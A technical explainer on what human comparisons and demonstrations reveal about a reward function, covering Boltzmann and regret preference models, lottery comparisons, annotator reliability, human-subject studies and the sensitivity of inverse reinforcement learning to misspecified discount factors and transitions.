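The results on comparisons so far depend on people making mistakes. In the Boltzmann model, a person picks the worse option more often when the two returns are close, so the error rate can reveal the size of the gap between them (cardinal information). Without noise, the person always picks the option with the higher return, which reveals only the order of the returns (ordinal information).

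In the two-state task with reward (−1, 0), a person who never errs always picks the trajectory with fewer stays. The answers would be the same under any reward with d > 0, so noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories reveal only the sign of d, as optimal demonstrations do. Boltzmann comparisons with β = 1 restrict the reward to the line d = 1. They also contain all the information in the noiseless answers, because people pick the better trajectory more than half the time.

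Mistakes reveal how much better one trajectory is than another only if the error rate depends on the gap in reward. Suppose a person always knows which trajectory is better but presses the wrong button one time in ten. The better trajectory then wins 90% of the time, whether it is better by 1 or by 100, and the learner again finds out only the order. Skalse and colleagues caution that many kinds of noise differ from Boltzmann noise in this way.

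### What noiseless comparisons determine

Which reward changes leave every noiseless comparison of segments the same depends on the task, so Skalse and colleagues prove a lower and an upper bound on the set of such changes. The set always includes multiplying every reward by the same positive number and changing the rewards of impossible transitions. Beyond these, it can include only zero-preserving monotonic transformations, which keep the rewards of all transitions in the same order and keep zero rewards at zero, because any other change alters the answer for some pair of single steps, or for a step and an empty segment.

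Some tasks reach the lower bound. Suppose an agent has one state and two actions, with rewards 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice returns 1 + γ, which ties with taking the second action once. Only rewards in the same ratio preserve this tie, so the reward can change only by scaling.

At the other extreme, suppose every episode ends after one step. No segment then adds two non-zero rewards together, so the answers depend only on the order of the rewards and on which are positive. Rewards of 1 and 2 could just as well be 1 and 1,000. (The example that Skalse and colleagues give for this bound has only one non-zero reward, so scaling and monotonic transformations coincide in it.)

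In the two-state task, the answers can leave more ambiguity than scaling alone but less than the upper bound allows. If the true reward is (1, 2), finishing once returns 2, which is more than staying twice (1.9) but less than staying three times (2.71). The answers therefore show that x is positive and that y is between 1.9x and 2.71x. If only the scale were unknown, y would be exactly 2x, while the upper bound would allow any y greater than x.

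For whole trajectories, Skalse and colleagues prove only a one-sided bound on which changes to the reward go undetected. Noiseless comparisons never reveal k-initial shaping, positive scaling or a mask of unreachable transitions. In the two-state task, these changes alone produce the whole region d > 0. In some other tasks, noiseless comparisons fail to reveal further changes, and the exact class of undetectable changes remains an open problem.

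### When the order is not enough to act on

Knox and colleagues give an example in which such a change matters. An agent chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of 0, and a risky one, which gives r_win or −10 with equal probability. Either action ends the episode. The risky action is better if r_win is 11, since it then averages 0.5, but worse if r_win is 9, since it then averages −0.5. In both cases, a person who never errs ranks winning first, the safe outcome second and losing last, so the agent can't learn which action is better even from unlimited answers.

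Winning was 11 better than the safe outcome and losing was 10 worse. Changing 11 to 9 alters the ratio between those gaps, which both shaping and scaling would preserve, so the change is neither shaping nor scaling.

An optimal demonstrator would show whether the risk is worth taking by either taking it or declining it, so perfect answers can be less useful than perfect behaviour for choosing a policy. But the demonstrator would not reveal that winning is better than losing, so neither source is less ambiguous than the other.

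This problem disappears when transitions are deterministic and people compare whole trajectories, because the best policy then produces the highest-ranked trajectory from each start state. But the ranking may still not be enough to compare policies that fall short of the best one. Suppose three actions end an episode with rewards 2, 0.5 and 0. An agent that takes the first and last equally often averages 1, more than the 0.5 it would get by always taking the middle action. If the middle reward were 1.9, the ranking would be the same, but always taking the middle action would be better than the mixture.

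Comparing segments of equal length can bring the problem back even without chance. In a second example from Knox and colleagues, the agent can exit directly from its start state or move to another state, from which it can exit or return. People compare single steps, rating the direct exit worst and the other three steps as equal. Suppose each of those three steps has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. If the direct exit has a reward of −3, the agent should take the detour, which has a total reward of −2. If the direct exit has a reward of −1.5, the agent should take it. People rank the single steps the same way in both cases.

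### Asking about gambles

People can give cardinal information without making mistakes if they compare lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. An experimenter could ask whether a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of losing is better than playing safe, instead of asking whether a certain win is. Someone who judges lotteries by expected return would choose the lottery if r_win is 11 and play safe if it is 9.

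Varying the odds reveals more. The person is indifferent when the chance p of winning satisfies

p · r_win − 10(1 − p) = 0.

The break-even chance is 10/21, or 47.6%, if winning pays 11, and 10/19, or 52.6%, if it pays 9. The learner gets the ratio between the two gaps by finding the odds at which the person's answer switches.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that choices among lotteries determine a utility function up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. Skalse and colleagues apply this to returns and prove that noiseless comparisons of lotteries determine the reward up to k-initial shaping, positive scaling and arbitrary changes to the reward on unreachable transitions. None of these changes affects the choice of policy.

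The theorem requires people to weigh each outcome by its probability. If someone treated a 50% chance of losing as though it were 60%, the learner would infer that losing is worse than it is.

### Reading the gaps from error rates

With Boltzmann noise, comparisons of single outcomes are enough to show whether the gamble is better than the safe outcome. If β = 0.1, people prefer the safe outcome to losing with probability 0.731. They prefer winning to the safe outcome with probability 0.750 if r_win is 11, and 0.711 if it is 9. The learner only has to check which of the two preferences has the higher probability.

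As with noisy demonstrators, rarer mistakes take more data to measure. At β = 1, people would wrongly pick the safe outcome over winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if r_win is 11 and once in 8,100 if it is 9.

Inferring the gaps this way requires a model of the errors. If β is unknown, comparisons of whole trajectories can't determine the scale of the reward, just as demonstrations can't, so in the two-state task they reveal only the sign of d. In general, they still reveal the ratios between gaps, so they narrow the reward to the same class as noiseless comparisons of lotteries do.

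The missing scale doesn't affect which policy is optimal, but it matters when a designer combines the learned reward with something measured in fixed units. For example, some training methods give the agent a fixed bonus for acting randomly, like the one the maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator receives. Doubling the learned reward would halve that bonus's weight relative to the reward.

The logistic formula is only one possible link between the gap in returns and people's errors. *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) describes a general model in which the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is g(z), where z is the difference between their returns. The noise curve g never falls as z rises, and g(z) + g(−z) = 1. A logistic curve gives Boltzmann comparisons, while a step from 0 to 1 gives noiseless ones. The paper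 also shows that, under the logistic model, a learner needs the fewest answers for pairs where people are almost equally likely to prefer either trajectory.

If g is known and always rising, the learner can invert it to recover each gap, just as log-odds invert the logistic curve, so the earlier results for Boltzmann comparisons still hold. A flat stretch in the curve can hide the size of a gap. For example, if people never err once the gap exceeds 8, comparing winning with the safe outcome can't show whether r_win is 9 or 11.

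### When the noise curve is unknown

Drago and colleagues assume that the learner knows the noise curve in advance, and Skalse and colleagues don't work out what happens if it is unknown. Some cardinal information can survive even if the learner knows only that the curve is always rising and is the same for every pair. A more reliable preference then means a larger gap, so the learner can rank the gaps by size from people's answers.

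In the gamble with β = 0.1 and r_win = 11, people prefer the safe outcome to losing with probability 0.731, winning to the safe outcome with probability 0.750, and winning to losing with probability 0.891. The learner can infer that the reward gap between winning and the safe outcome is larger than the gap between the safe outcome and losing, so the agent should take the risk at even odds. But it can't infer how much larger. The three reward gaps are 10, 11 and 21 when r_win = 11, and 10, 20 and 30 when r_win = 20. The second set would produce the same probabilities if a different increasing curve related reward gaps to choices. If the chance of winning fell to 40%, the risky action would average −1.6 under the first reward and 2 under the second, so the learner couldn't tell whether to take the risk.

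More varied outcomes reduce this ambiguity. Suppose people prefer a to b as often as they prefer b to c. The two gaps must then be equal, and the gap between a and c must be twice as large. With enough intermediate outcomes, a learner could build a scale this way and determine both the curve and the gaps, except for the unit of measurement. In the two-state task, discounting provides the scale. The first unnecessary stay lowers the return by d and the second by 0.9d, so the error rates trace the curve in units of d, though the size of d remains unknown.

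This argument fails if the curve varies between pairs. For instance, people might watch more carefully when a clip shows a loss, and so make fewer mistakes about it. A learner that ignored this would overestimate how bad the loss was. If the curve could vary in any way that still favours the better option, the learner could recover only the order of the outcomes.

The table summarises what comparisons of the three outcomes reveal when β = 0.1 and r_win = 11.

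| What the learner knows about errors | What the answers reveal | When the learner knows the best action |
|---|---|---|
| The exact noise curve, including β | Winning is 11 better than the safe outcome, and losing is 10 worse | At any odds |
| The curve is logistic, but β is unknown | The gaps are in the ratio 11 to 10 | At any odds |
| One rising curve applies to every pair | Winning gains more than losing costs | If the chance of winning is at least 50% |
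| People pick the better option more than half the time | Winning is best and losing is worst | Only if the outcome is certain |

### Several people of unknown reliability

Pooling answers from several people can produce an unfamiliar relationship between error rate and reward gap, even if each person fits a simple model. Suppose half the people always pick the better outcome and the other half guess. The better outcome is then chosen with probability 0.75 however large the reward gap is, so the pooled answers reveal only the order of the outcomes.

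The learner can detect that these answers don't fit the Boltzmann model. In that model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If winning beats the safe outcome with odds of 3 to 1, and the safe outcome beats losing with the same odds, winning should beat losing with odds of 9 to 1, or probability 0.9. In the pooled answers, that probability is 0.75.

Knowing who gave each answer helps, but it can introduce a new ambiguity. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each person a separate trust parameter, which replaces β and can be zero or negative. The log-odds of each answer equal that person's trust times the difference in return, so a person with zero trust guesses, and one with negative trust tends to pick the worse option.

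Suppose two people compare finishing at once with staying once, and their log-odds of preferring to finish at once are 1 and −0.5. The reward could be (−1, 0), with trust values of 1 and −0.5. It could also be (1, 0), with trust values of −1 and 0.5, in which case the agent should stay forever. The answers show that the two people disagree and that the first is twice as consistent, but not which of them is right. Without a further assumption, the learner can't determine even the sign of d, which it could learn from a single reliable person.

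Hosseini and colleagues prove that if the comparisons overlap enough, the only ambiguities left in the trajectories' returns are this reversal, an unknown scale and an added constant. Chains of compared pairs must connect all the trajectories, even without the answers from people with zero trust. Chains of people must also connect everyone with non-zero trust, and neighbours in each chain must both have compared at least one pair whose returns differ.

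They resolve the reversal by assuming that reliable people outnumber those who systematically give the wrong answer. Their algorithm starts with a reward of zero and equal trust in everyone, so the first update follows the majority. In simulations with three reliable people and one who reversed the preferences, the algorithm learned the correct direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable person and three who reversed the preferences, it learned the wrong direction in every run.

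The result depended on the algorithm's starting point as much as on the people. When the algorithm began with a large random reward instead, it learned the correct direction in only 36% of the runs with three reliable people. The simulated people also labelled separate sets of pairs, so the theorem's overlap condition did not hold. Hosseini and colleagues explain that fitting one reward model to everyone's answers still linked them, but do not claim that this guarantees identification.

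### When people cannot choose

An answer close to 50/50 can mean that two trajectories are equally good, or that each is better in a different way. Drago and colleagues' multi-objective model separates these cases by also allowing the answers "equal" and "incomparable". In this model, incomparable pairs, which are commonly discarded, show where the objectives conflict.

In the model, each possible answer has a score, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The score for preferring the first trajectory is half the sum of its advantages on all objectives, and the score for preferring the second is the negative of that. "Equal" has a constant score. The score for "incomparable" rises with the product of the spread of the advantages and the person's sensitivity to conflict.

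Suppose one drive is 3 better than another on speed and 3 worse on safety. These differences cancel, so a person who had to choose would pick each drive half the time, as if the drives were identical. With typical settings (a score of 1 for "equal", a baseline of 0 for "incomparable" and a sensitivity of 1), the person calls these drives incomparable with probability 0.94, compared with 0.17 for two identical drives.

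The ratio between the two clear preferences depends only on the sum of the advantages, so in this model a learner could discard the other answers and still recover the sum of the objectives from the error rates. This requires a fixed noise level for the clear preferences, just as determining the scale in the Boltzmann model requires a known β.

The other answers add information about the conflict but not its strength, because every answer probability stays the same if the differences between the objectives double and the person's sensitivity halves.

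Drago and colleagues acknowledge that people may also call trajectories incomparable because the question is ambiguous or information is missing, but their model covers only conflict between objectives. If a person gave this answer because a clip was too blurry to judge, the learner would infer a conflict that might not exist.

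## What if people judge decisions rather than summed reward?

The results on comparisons so far assume that people score a segment by its summed reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how well the agent acts. In their regret model, a person prefers the segment whose actions fall less short of optimal, even if the other segment collects more reward. Under this model, comparisons reveal different things about the reward.

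### The regret of a segment

The regret of an action is the negative of its optimal advantage, so it measures how much expected return the agent loses by taking that action. The regret of a segment is the discounted sum of the regrets of its actions. In the Boltzmann version of the model, the log-odds of preferring segment A to segment B equal β times the amount by which B's regret exceeds A's.

The formula simplifies when transitions are deterministic. Let V(s) be the best return available from state s. An action that earns r and leads from s to s′ then has regret V(s) − [r + γV(s′)]. When we add these up along a segment, the values of the intermediate states cancel, as they do in potential shaping. For a segment of n steps with partial return G, this leaves

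regret = V(s₀) − [G + γⁿV(sₙ)].

The bracketed term is the best total the agent can still achieve after completing the segment, so regret is how much the segment lowered the best achievable return.

Suppose an agent is five steps from a goal in a corridor, each step gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a return of −2, so someone who judges by return is equally likely to pick either. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. At β = 1, someone who judges by regret prefers the first clip with probability 0.982.

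The two models can also favour opposite clips. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher return, because the crash has not happened yet and the scrape lowers the second clip's return, but the second clip has the lower regret.

The models agree if transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. The start values then cancel and the end values are zero. Two complete replies to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends with the reply.

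When outcomes depend on chance, the simplified formula would count bad luck as regret. Knox and colleagues avoid this by replacing r + γV(s′) with its average over the possible next states. Buying a winning lottery ticket then has the same regret as buying a losing one.

### Why regret comparisons reveal the best policy

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret comparisons always identify the set of optimal policies. Their proof relies on regret having a known minimum of zero, which a segment reaches exactly when all its actions are optimal.

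If a learner finds a reward that reproduces every answer probability, that reward must rank all segments in the same order as the true reward, including ties. The segments at the top of the ranking are the optimal ones, so both rewards have the same optimal segments. An action is optimal in a state exactly when it appears there in some optimal segment. The two rewards therefore have the same optimal actions in every state, and so the same optimal policies. This argument requires an optimal segment of the chosen length starting from every state, which exists if segments can continue past the end of an episode.

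The argument depends only on the order of the segments, so it holds even if people sometimes make mistakes, as long as they pick the segment with lower regret more than half the time. In the earlier choice between a safe action and a risky one, noiseless comparisons by return could not show which action was better. But someone who judges by regret ranks both outcomes of the risky action above the safe one if the reward for winning is 11, and below it if the reward is 9.

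A reward offset also changes the preferences of a person who judges by regret. In the two-state task, adding 2 to both rewards changes them from (−1, 0) to (1, 2). The probability that this person prefers one finish to one stay then falls from 0.731 to 0.0003, because finishing has a regret of 8 under the new rewards.

The proof also holds when the discount factor is unknown, but the learner must then use the reward it inferred with the discount factor it inferred. Suppose the true reward is (1, 22) and γ is 0.95. Finishing is best, and an unnecessary stay has a regret of 0.1. The reward (1, 11) with γ = 0.9 gives the same regret, so it fits all one-step comparisons and also makes finishing best. But an agent that used (1, 11) with the true discount factor of 0.95 would stay forever.

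### The same rewards as noisy demonstrations

If β and γ are known, Boltzmann regret comparisons of all segments of a given length leave exactly the same rewards possible as the policy of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. This is a deduction from the results of Skalse and colleagues, not a published theorem.

A regret comparison depends on the reward only through the optimal advantages, so rewards with the same advantages produce the same answers. To see that the answers also determine the advantages, consider one-step segments. Dividing the log-odds by β gives the difference

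A*(s₁, a₁) − A*(s₂, a₂),

where A* is the optimal advantage. These differences fix all the advantages up to a common constant. Since the highest advantage in every state is zero, the constant is fixed too. Rewards have no such reference point, which is why equal-length comparisons by return can't reveal an offset.

This also works for longer segments. Optimal segments have zero regret, so the comparisons determine the regret of every segment. The regret of a particular action is the lowest regret among segments that begin with that action, because the later actions in the lowest-regret segment are optimal.

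A Boltzmann-rational policy also determines the optimal advantages and depends only on them. Regret comparisons therefore cannot distinguish the same rewards that the policy cannot, which are those that differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. If the segments cover only reachable states, the rewards of unreachable transitions are also undetermined, as with recorded demonstrations.

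In the two-state task, both kinds of data restrict the reward to the line 0.1y − x = 1. A person comparing one finish with one stay prefers each with the same probability that the demonstrator chooses it, because both probabilities depend on the same difference in advantage.

The comparison format alone therefore doesn't make data more informative about the reward. When people compared whole trajectories by return, their answers revealed the difference in value between start states because they took that difference into account. Someone who judges by regret is indifferent between two optimal trajectories from different start states, even if one earns 100 more. In the parcel example, they are also indifferent between a delivery that arrives intact and one that arrives broken.

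Whether people count luck is separate from whether they look ahead. Knox and colleagues suggest that the simplified regret formula may suit people who judge outcomes, even in tasks with chance. With its sign reversed, the formula gives the change in expected return over the segment, including the effect of luck. Someone who judges this way would prefer the intact parcel. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, the same reasoning as above shows that this person's Boltzmann comparisons leave open only potential shaping and the rewards of impossible transitions.

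The equality between regret comparisons and demonstrations also depends on noise. Noiseless regret comparisons can reveal more than optimal demonstrations, because an optimal demonstrator never takes a bad action and so can't show which of two bad actions is worse. If three actions end an episode with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the demonstrator always takes the first, but a person who compares them without error will also rank the second above the third. Knox and colleagues describe an optimal demonstration as a statement that no other segment is better, which leaves open whether the others are equally good.

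### Which model fits people's answers?

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people's judgments of a delivery van's movements in a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination added 50 to the reward and hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and either one ended the episode. Each move subtracted 1 on ordinary road or 2 on brick, while coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. The participants, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, first learned these rewards and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments.

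The researchers collected data from 143 people and used the data from 50. They removed 58 people for poor scores on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. This left 1,812 answers, including "same" but excluding "can't tell".

They scored each model by its cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual answers. A lower loss is better. Each model used the true reward with a scaling factor, which they fitted on part of the data and tested on the rest.

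| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Both answers always equally likely | 0.69 |
| Return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicted the answers better, but neither model predicted them well. A loss of 0.57 is equivalent to giving every actual answer a probability of about 0.56, and a loss of 0.62 corresponds to 0.54. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because any model that only predicts a preference has a loss of at least 0.69 on an answer of "same".

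A second test supports the idea that people look beyond the reward inside a clip. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more. The correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups of pairs large enough to test.

The researchers also fitted a model that could weigh the start value, the return and the end value separately, and its loss was 0.548. Relative to a weight of 1 for the return, the end value had a weight of 0.94 and the start value −0.53. In the regret model these weights are 1 and −1, and in the return model both are 0. People in this study therefore seem to have given almost full weight to where the van ended up, but only about half the weight the regret model gives to where it started.

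Subtracting only part of the start value would change what the comparisons reveal. Suppose potential shaping makes every trajectory from start state B worth 100 more. A person who subtracts the full start value gives the same answers as before. A person who counts the full end value but subtracts only 53% of the start value scores segments from B 47 higher, so comparisons between segments from different start states would reveal the shaping.

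The regret model also needed fewer human answers to learn a good reward. When the researchers split the data into training sets of about 180 answers or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies. With sets of about 20 to 90 answers, the regret model produced them more often than the other model did.

Several features of the study limit what it can establish about people in general:

- Participants judged one map with rewards that the researchers had taught them, not a task in which they had goals of their own.
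- The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagree. They later added pairs meant to help the return model, because without them it learned rewards that led to worse results than acting at random.
- Transitions were deterministic, so the answers can't show whether people judge decisions or count luck as well.
- The regret model assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour. The researchers made this difficult on purpose, but people may find it much harder in a task they don't understand.

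### When people are wrong about what comes next

Someone can judge a decision only by what they believe will follow from it. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot on a grid that has to reach a treasure quickly. In one clip it takes one step left, and in another it takes two steps right. A person who thinks the left side is a dead end prefers the second clip. A person who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, prefers the first.

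Suppose the person believes the grid wraps around, but it does not. The person likes the step to the left, so a learner with the correct layout and a regret model of preferences infers a large reward at the left end of the grid, where there is nothing the person wants.

In Marklund and Van Roy's own model, people score a segment by its bootstrapped return:

score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + V(sₙ).

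V is the return the person expects after the segment, which may be inaccurate. The learner fits both r and V to the answers. In the treasure example, it can explain the preference for going left with a high V at the left end, without changing the reward there.

An experimenter can separate the two by choosing which segments to compare. If two segments end in the same state, V adds the same amount to both, so the person compares them by return alone. For instance, the experimenter could compare a step into the leftmost cell with an empty segment that consists of that cell. The log-odds of preferring the step are β times its reward, whatever the person thinks lies beyond that cell. Comparing two empty segments shows which state the person thinks is more promising.

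A learner can't separate reward from belief in this way if the two segments in each pair always share a start state. Adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step and subtracting Φ from V changes both segments' scores by −Φ(s₀), so the answers stay the same. In chess, the learner could then explain a preference for capturing the queen either as a reward for the capture or as a belief that it helps to win. If the learner knows that V is zero at the end of the game, the two explanations differ only by potential shaping, so they lead to the same optimal policy, even though they give different accounts of what the person wants.

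Marklund and Van Roy prove that the inferred reward ranks futures as the person would, provided that the long-run behaviour the person imagines doesn't depend on where the segment ends. This condition excludes someone who thinks one wrong step could trap the agent for good. The researchers also report simulations in which their method recovered the reward even though the simulated person had false beliefs.

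As evidence that people look ahead, they cite Christiano and colleagues' observation that rewards learned with the return model tended to anticipate future reward. The delivery van study also fits this, though not perfectly. Bootstrapped return gives the start value a weight of 0 and regret gives it a weight of −1, so the fitted weight of −0.53 is about halfway between them.

### Teaching people how to judge

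A designer can try to get people to answer the way a preference model assumes, instead of looking for a model that fits how they already answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training an agent on people's judgments.) They tried to change how people turned their values into answers, not the values themselves.

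In the first experiment, the interface displayed each clip's return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. A designer can do this only if they already know the reward, so the experiment tested whether people can be influenced at all. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised with feedback. The researchers then asked them to pick the path with the higher "score so far" or the higher "biggest possible final score". A follow-up trained people the same way on the delivery task but collected their answers on a new task with a spaceship and different rewards.

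The third experiment changed only the question participants saw. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", the return group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows the share of answers that matched those an error-free follower of the target model would have given. In each cell, the first figure is for the control group and the second is for the group the researchers tried to influence.

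| Method | People per group | Target: return | Target: regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same task | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All four methods moved answers towards return by a statistically significant amount. Only the first two did so for regret. In every control group, however, regret already matched more answers than return did, which left less room for improvement. Participants trained on regret also found it harder to concentrate during the spaceship task than those trained on return, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculations tired them. (The paper's summary table lists a small improvement in accuracy for the regret question, but the detailed results show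 the small fall given here.)

Another follow-up added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so that good decisions could have bad outcomes. Asking about decision-making lowered the match with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge the change in expected return, but it raised the match with that model only from 67.8% to 69.4%. Neither change was significant. By another measure, the second question unintentionally made the answers fit the regret model significantly better. Wording can evidently affect how people judge, but a designer can't assume it will have the intended effect.

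Answers may have fit better only because the training taught people more about the rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubt this explains much, because one group's answers would then fit both models best, and no group's did. The small groups are a greater concern. In most groups, nine or ten people gave all the answers, but the significance tests compare individual answers, so the results may depend heavily on who took part. The researchers also excluded many participants, and the share varied between groups. In the main training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from each of the control and return groups but only 1 of 11 from the regret group.

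Training people to follow a model doesn't remove the ambiguity that the model leaves. In the main training experiment, people trained to judge by return did so more consistently, but the rewards learned from their answers often led to poor policies. The researchers suspected that the data contained too few pairs in which one clip ended early, the kind that reveals a reward offset. When they added 50 such pairs with simulated answers, the learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

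A designer who can influence how people judge could also ask for both kinds of judgment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that comparisons by return show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while those by regret show that buying the ticket was a bad decision. In the two-state task, comparing one finish with one stay gives y − x = 1 by return and 0.1y − x = 1 by regret. Only the true reward, (−1, 0), satisfies both equations.

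## What happens to inference from demonstrations when the model of the demonstrator is wrong?

Demonstrators, like people who compare clips, may not behave as the learner assumes. In the two-state task, a learner that sees a demonstrator finish with probability 0.731 infers that d = 1 only because it assumes the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and γ = 0.9.

A model of the demonstrator specifies how far ahead the person plans, whether the plan allows for later mistakes, what the person believes each action will lead to, how much they discount later rewards, and which kinds of mistake they make more often than others. Skalse argues that any such model will contain errors outside very narrow domains, because a full account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology.

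Learning the model from data as well doesn't remove the problem. Skalse recounts that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases and rewards in separate steps and ran into serious practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that degenerate solutions are always available to a learner that infers both at once from a single stream of behaviour and favours simple explanations. In the two-state task, for instance, someone who always finishes could have positive d and act optimally, or have negative d and always pick the worse action.

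### Errors that do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors a learner can afford. Let g be the function that turns the demonstrator's true reward R* into behaviour, and let f be the function that the learner assumes. With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward R₁ for which

f(R₁) = g(R*).

The model f is robust to this error if R₁ is always equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence: the rewards have the same optimal policies, or they put all policies in the same order. They also require that f would meet the chosen standard if it were correct, and that f can produce every policy that g can, so that the learner never observes behaviour that is impossible under f.

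Suppose the model f would meet the standard if it were correct. When f is wrong, it is still harmless exactly when the demonstrator behaves as f predicts for some reward equivalent to the true one. For example, assuming the wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward, which doesn't change the order of the policies.

The table gives the errors that the usual models tolerate.

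| Assumed demonstrator | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the order of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and even the correct model does not determine the order |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong β, and others with no simple description | A wrong β |

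The optimality model is fragile because it relies entirely on which actions the person takes. If someone who usually finishes stays by mistake even once, a learner that assumes every action is optimal would conclude that d = 0.

Errors in the model of the demonstrator do less harm when the learner uses the Boltzmann model. Suppose the demonstrator makes a mistake 10% of the time, regardless of how much reward the mistake loses. Under (−1, 0), this person finishes with probability 0.9, and the learner infers d = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 instead of 1. This estimate is too large but has the right sign, so the agent still finishes.

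The learner can still get the order of the other actions wrong. If three actions each end the episode, with rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the demonstrator takes them with probabilities 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15, the learner correctly identifies the best action but infers that the third is better than the second.

A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator can violate even the weaker guarantee, because the bonus for acting randomly can make a worse action more likely than a better one. With reward (−0.5, 0) and β = 1, finishing is best, but this demonstrator finishes with probability only 0.44. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that d is about −0.02. An agent trained on the result stays forever and gets a true return of −5.

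### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove this for discounting in every model of behaviour whose predictions are unaffected by potential shaping, and for transitions in every model whose predictions are unaffected by S′-redistribution, as long as the agent's actions affect which state it reaches next.

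In the two-state task, suppose that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator has reward (−1, 0), β = 1 and γ = 0.9, but the learner assumes γ = 0.89. The person finishes with probability 0.731, so the learner looks for rewards that satisfy

0.11y − x = 1.

The true reward satisfies this equation, but so does (21, 200). Under (21, 200), staying forever is worth about 191 at γ = 0.89, so finishing is better. At the correct discount factor, γ = 0.9, staying is worth 210, so an agent trained on this reward stays forever and gets a true return of −10.

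The learner went wrong because shaping has to match the discount factor. Moving reward from one step to another leaves the policy unchanged only if the later reward compensates for the discounting. If the learner uses the wrong factor, the compensation is slightly off, and a large enough shift makes this error outweigh everything the person cares about. Here the agent fails when y is above 100. If the learner had assumed γ = 0.899, the agent would fail only when y is above 1,000.

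Training the agent with the assumed discount factor doesn't guarantee a good result either. Suppose the person's reward is (21, 200), the person discounts at 0.89, and the learner assumes 0.9. The learner may infer (−1, 0) and train an agent that finishes, even though staying is better under the person's reward at γ = 0.9. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the designer considers the person's impatience a mistake or a preference.

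Wrong transition probabilities cause a similar problem through S′-redistribution. Suppose someone on a grid always walks right because each step right is worth 1. The learner wrongly thinks the floor is slippery, so that an attempt to go right ends up right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. It could then infer a reward of −1 for moving right and 2 for each of the two diagonals, since these average 1. If it also infers the opposite rewards for moves to the left, 1 for left and −2 for each diagonal, its rewards fit the person's behaviour. But the real floor isn't slippery, so an agent trained there on these rewards walks left. If the learner thought that people slipped only 1% of the time, the same failure would require diagonal rewards of 199.

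### Small errors in the worst case

In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct policies, but they could not test this with their yes-or-no standards. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced those standards with STARC, a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and ignores differences due to shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. Two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all policies the same way and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart. A small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss, measured as a share of the range of possible returns.

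By this measure, the presumption was wrong in the worst case. A wrong β is still harmless, but if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the real one, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. The same holds if the assumed transition probabilities are wrong, even for a single action in a single state.

Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the policy, which arise whenever a learner estimates a policy from finite data. They prove that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward can guarantee a distance below 1 under such errors. In the two-state task at β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator finishes with probability 0.5003 under (0.999, 10) and 0.4975 under (1.001, 10). The policies are almost the same, but finishing is best under the first reward and staying is best under the second, so the distance between the rewards is 1.

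The distance in the theorem can be at its maximum even when the wrong choice loses little return. In that example, the wrong choice under (0.999, 10) lowers the return by only 0.01, but this is the whole difference between the best and worst returns. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't exclude such cases, because shaping can make the rewards large while the difference in return between policies stays tiny.

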